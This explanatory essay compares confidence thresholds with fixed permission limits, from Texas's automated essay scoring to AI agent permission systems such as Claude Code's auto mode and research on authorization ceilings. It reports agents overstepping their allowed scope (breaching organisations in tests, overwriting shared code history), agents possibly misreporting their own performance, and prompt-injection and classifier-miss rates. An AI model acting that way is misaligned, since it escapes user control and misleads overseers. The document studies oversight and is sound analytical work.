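Texas openly uses a machine's confidence to help decide who marks written answers in school tests that matter to millions of children. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has marked these answers. For each question, it was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored. A person marks the answer when the engine has low confidence in its score or when the answer contains something unfamiliar, such as slang or another language. People also mark a random sample, which brings their share to about a quarter of all answers. The Texas Education Agency expected to save US$15–20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to under 2,000.

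The random sample lets the agency look for mistakes the engine made with high confidence, as the clerk's random checks do at the refund desk. Families don't need to understand the engine to challenge a score. They can read the child's answer and the scoring guide, and ask for a person to mark it again. Unlike Mr. Hobbs at the refund desk, a pupil needn't prove that the machine's confidence was too high. The state charges $50 unless the score goes up, which favours families and school districts that can afford to risk the fee.

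A dispute soon tested the arrangement. On one English test in late 2023, nearly eight in ten written answers received a zero. The agency attributed this to a new marking scheme and to the many pupils retaking the test after failing it. Both explanations are plausible, but the engine was introduced at about the same time, so the results alone can't separate its effect from theirs. An independent reviewer would need to have people mark a large sample of the zeros without seeing the engine's scores.

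In August 2024 several school districts sued to stop the state from using the results to rate schools, arguing in part that nobody had independently validated the engine. A judge blocked the ratings, but an appeals court later allowed the state to publish them. Rescoring can correct one pupil's mark for $50, but a school with 400 pupils would have to risk $20,000 to have one answer from each pupil rescored.

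## How do AI agents get permission to act, and can confidence work inside a fixed limit?

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands in one session. Most are harmless, but one that posts private code on a public website can't be undone. The agent's developer has to decide which commands it may run without a person checking them first. Anthropic, which sells a programming agent called Claude Code, has published detailed data on how people supervise it and how often its automatic checks fail.

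### Allowed commands, approval prompts and a second model

At first, Claude Code asked its user to approve every file change and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do nearly anything the user could do on the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls those settings "purposefully conservative". Users who grew tired of the prompts could turn them off or write allow rules, which form a permission list of commands the agent may run without asking.

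In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks:

1. A fixed list allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. The user's own narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, also apply.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later in the project's version history.
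3. Every other action goes to the second model, called the classifier. It makes a quick first check that leans towards blocking. If that check raises an objection, the classifier reasons at more length and makes the final decision.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

The first two steps work as a permission list. The third resembles a confidence rule, but the estimate comes from a separate classifier model instead of the agent, and its output is yes or no, not a probability. The classifier has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Reyes's payment service similarly never reads the customer's message, but it applies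 fixed limits instead of making a judgement as the classifier does.

Some limits apply whatever the user asks for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets or private code outside, and that an organisation can add other prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier could still let a forbidden action through if it misreads what the action does.

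OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has comparable modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Developers of cloud management systems tend to be more cautious. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found that the language model usually interprets the problem and proposes a plan, while other software checks the plan and keeps the authority to carry it out.

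### How people use the permission modes

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, which suggests that they review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. Some of those rejections would have been about taste or design rather than safety.

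Many users had also written lists so broad that they hardly limited anything. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode sets the very broad rules aside because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

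Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who don't approve actions beforehand also have more reason to interrupt, and those who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up earlier. An interruption can also come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

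Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. This is weak evidence that the agent can identify when it needs help. Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the count can't include times when it should have asked but didn't.

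Anthropic examined 998,481 actions taken outside Claude Code by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, some of which may have been simulations.

### Error rates of automated approval

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first check blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaches. Adding a slower second check cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

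In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The refund software could make the same kind of mistake by treating a customer's complaint as the owner's permission to pay. Anthropic says that auto mode can't replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

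An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope of the action was not. The miss rate was 81% across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the misses never reached the classifier, because the agent made the risky change by editing a project file, which step 2 allows. The scenarios were much harder than everyday work, so 81% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use. The result shows that a fixed permission can be too broad even when the model used with it is cautious. For example, permission to edit files in a folder is safe only if none of those files controls something important.

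The August announcement also compared auto mode with people. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a programming job and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

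Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's database was at stake, because they weren't working on their own code and approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The commands were also easier to judge than the ambiguous cases, because anyone who read them could see the danger.

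Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The effect of review is easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review. Codex may do better now, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review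 shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage even if every check on the agent's judgement failed.

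### Written limits and enforced limits

Events in 2026 support Willison's preference. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during security tests. In August METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described how OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during another test. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

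People had decided what these agents were supposed to work on, but writing down a scope doesn't enforce it. That is why the payment service applies the $50 limit in Reyes's entry. The incidents are equally evidence against relying on a threshold that the agent is merely told to follow.

### The case against static permissions

Some researchers think that even an enforced list is the wrong tool for agents. Shi, Du and colleagues argue in *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent security, that fixed permissions suit conventional software because its behaviour is predictable. An agent's actions depend on what it has just read, so a misleading web page can make it less trustworthy while its permissions stay the same.

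Their best example is permission to read email. An agent might use it to summarise meeting notes or to find messages that would help someone take over an account. The permission list has one entry for both uses, so an auditor who checked only whether the agent was allowed to read email would find nothing wrong. Permission to issue refunds leaves less room for hidden purposes, because paying $40 has much the same effect whatever the reason.

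Shi and colleagues would make permission depend on trust and risk at the moment of action. They multiply a score for the agent's information by a score for its plan and divide the result by the risk of the action:

safety margin = (*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub>) / *R*.

The agent acts alone if the margin is above a high threshold and asks a person if it is between that threshold and a low one. Below the low threshold, the system refuses. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 1, and an agent scores 0.9 for information and 0.8 for its plan, giving it a trust of 0.72. It could act alone on a task with a risk of 0.3, because the margin is 0.72 / 0.3, or 2.4. At a risk of 0.5 the margin is 1.44, so it would have to ask, and at 0.9 the margin is 0.8, so the system would refuse. If the agent then read a suspicious document and its information score fell to 0.4, the margin on the first task would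 drop to about 1.07, and it would have to ask about that task too.

Requiring more trust for riskier actions is close to Chow's method of raising the threshold as mistakes become more serious. Unlike a list, this approach can reduce the agent's authority within seconds, before Reyes knows that anything has changed. But somebody has to measure trust, and a document that misleads the agent may also mislead the software that scores the agent, leaving the score high when it should fall.

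Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that static permissions fail. It relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and deletes everything if that program stops. Anyone who could always predict whether the agent would break its permissions could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

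The proof shows that no test can perfectly predict an agent's behaviour. Limits can still be useful, because a gateway can refuse every deletion without predicting whether the agent will request one. Similarly, Reyes's payment service blocks an $80 refund regardless of the reasoning behind the request. The email example is the better argument, because a gateway that has to allow some uses of a permission can't distinguish good uses from bad ones based on the permission alone.

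### Evidence beneath a fixed ceiling

Three papers from 2026 let an agent's authority change with the evidence, but set a ceiling that the evidence can't raise. The European Union's machinery rules similarly let a robot learn within a fixed task and movement space.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the most general version. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the authority the agent starts with, and the kinds of change that the grant can survive. At time *t* the agent's active authority is

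*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*,

meaning whatever part of the proposed authority lies inside the ceiling. Suppose Reyes sets a ceiling of $50 and starts the software at $20. After a month of good results it might rise to $50. If someone proposes $80 on the strength of a perfect record, the formula still gives $50. The limit can fall at any time without evidence, but only a new grant from Reyes can lift the ceiling.

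A separate check determines whether the grant still applies. If the supplier replaces the model and the grant doesn't cover such a change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next payment, even a payment of $10. A grant may also stop applying because the agent's task changes, even if the agent doesn't. For example, a programming agent that moves from testing code to releasing it keeps the same tools, but its next mistake could reach customers.

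Zhang and Zhang do not let performance evidence change the ceiling, partly because the agent often produces that evidence itself. Software that grades its own refund decisions could report a month without errors when it had made some. Even accurate results show only that the agent handled past cases competently, and it might still miss a new kind of fraud.

The paper proves that no protected effect can fall outside the ceilings users have granted. Every effect of an action lies within what the action requested, every approved request lies within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. The proof assumes that a monitor checks every protected action, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that no action does more than its request states. A tool that requests a $50 refund and also changes the customer's address would break the third assumption. The paper reports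 no measurements, and it guarantees only that effects stay within the ceiling, so every refund within the ceiling could still be wrong.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), confidence can only reduce authority. A company might allow an agent to read, create, delete and export records. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the system writes a short-lived "intent certificate" that covers reading and summarising, then hides the tools for deleting and exporting. This answers part of the email objection, because permission depends on the current request as well as the company's policy.

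The system also estimates how well it has understood the request. If its confidence is low, it asks the user to clarify. If its confidence is medium, it prepares a draft for someone to review. It may act immediately only if its confidence is high and the task is low-risk. High confidence never allows it to take an action that the company's policy forbids.

Zhu and Wang tested this with three openly available models on 34 invented tasks, each repeated three times. In 198 trials, the request was ambiguous or something was trying to mislead the agent. The system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request but carried out none of them. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate didn't contain a tight enough limit.

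The absence of unsafe actions can't be credited to the certificates alone, because they were added to an existing system, OpenPort, that already held risky changes as drafts for a person to review. In a simpler scripted test, OpenPort prevented every unsafe action without the certificates. Drafts can still lead to harm if the reviewer approves them as readily as the users who approve 97% of prompts.

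The combined system was also barely usable. In 108 trials with ordinary requests, it completed none outright and produced 36 acceptable drafts. Sixty-seven trials failed because the model called a tool incorrectly. When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for reading the certificates, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the acceptable ones fell from 36 to 15. Better models might make fewer incorrect tool calls, but the test can't show how much of the trade-off would remain.

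*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a method that lets an agent's authority recover as well as shrink. The method checks whether the evidence behind that authority is valid and whether it still applies to present conditions. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in a calm market. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The agent's authority might then shrink to smaller trades, trades a person approves, or advice alone, and recover when the evidence applies again.

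The method also handles actions waiting in a queue. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number, and every approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. If an order approved under version 41 is still waiting when the authority shrinks and becomes version 42, the final gateway rejects it. Reyes would need something similar if she held refunds until closing time and cut the limit from $50 to $20 at noon.

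Shajari ran scripted scenarios for one trading set-up with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected out-of-date orders. The tests checked whether the program follows its design, not whether the chosen evidence predicts safe trading or whether the method works in other fields.

None of the three papers determines where to put the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one keeps interrupting useful work.

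### The cost of each rule on 1,000 refunds

To compare the options, suppose the refund desk receives 700 small claims and 300 large ones. A wrong decision costs $50 on a small claim and $500 on a large one, while a review costs $5 and catches every error. The software's confidence varies among claims of each size.

| Claims | Software's accuracy | Cost if the software decides | Cost if the clerk reviews |
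|---|---|---|---|
| 600 small, surer | 99% | $300 | $3,000 |
| 100 small, less sure | 80% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 200 large, surer | 97% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 large, less sure | 70% | $15,000 | $500 |

Reviewing everything would cost $5,000. The total for each rule comes from adding one figure from every row.

| Rule | What the software decides alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list by size | All small claims | $2,800 |
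| Flat 95% confidence rule | All surer claims, small and large | $4,300 |
| Permission list with a confidence condition | Surer small claims | $2,300 |
| Threshold weighted by cost, with accurate confidence | Surer small claims | $2,300 |
| The same threshold, if the software believes it is 99.5% accurate on the surer large claims | All surer claims, small and large | $4,300 |

The flat confidence rule does worse than the plain list because it treats a $500 mistake like a $50 one. Chow's formula corrects this by setting the threshold at 90% for small claims and 99% for large ones. If the software's confidence is accurate, it then makes the cheapest choice in every row, and nobody needs to write a list. But if its confidence is 2.5 percentage points too high on 200 claims, the total cost rises by $2,000.

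The list with a confidence condition is a small example of a fixed ceiling. If the software became certain about everything, it would decide all 700 small claims and the total would rise to $2,800. Without the ceiling, it would decide all 1,000 claims and the total would be $19,300.

The ceiling costs money when the software's accuracy matches its confidence. If the software really is 99.5% accurate on the large claims where its confidence is higher, letting it decide them lowers the total cost to $1,800 per thousand claims. A shop that keeps those claims for the clerk still pays $2,300, which is $500 more.

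Reyes can weigh that $500 against the $2,000 she would lose if the true accuracy were 97%. Letting the software decide the large claims it is more confident about pays off on average only if she is at least 80% sure of the higher accuracy figure. If she thinks the two figures are equally likely, she should leave the ceiling where it is and have the clerk review another batch of 200. He would find two or fewer mistakes about 92% of the time if the accuracy were 99.5%, but only about 6% of the time if it were 97%. Finding two or fewer would therefore make her about 94% sure of the higher figure, enough to justify a new entry for those claims.

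A ceiling is easier to set for refunds than for an agent's commands, because the size of a refund shows exactly what a mistake would cost. Anthropic points out that a command routinely used to send code to a private team folder can expose company secrets if it sends the code to a public one. A ceiling for agents therefore has to cover what a command sends and where, as well as the command's name, and the system can only estimate some of these.

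The batch of 200 is also a weaker test if the clerk misses half of the errors. If the software is 97% accurate, he would then report two or fewer errors about 42% of the time, and Reyes could easily raise the ceiling for software that isn't accurate enough to justify it.
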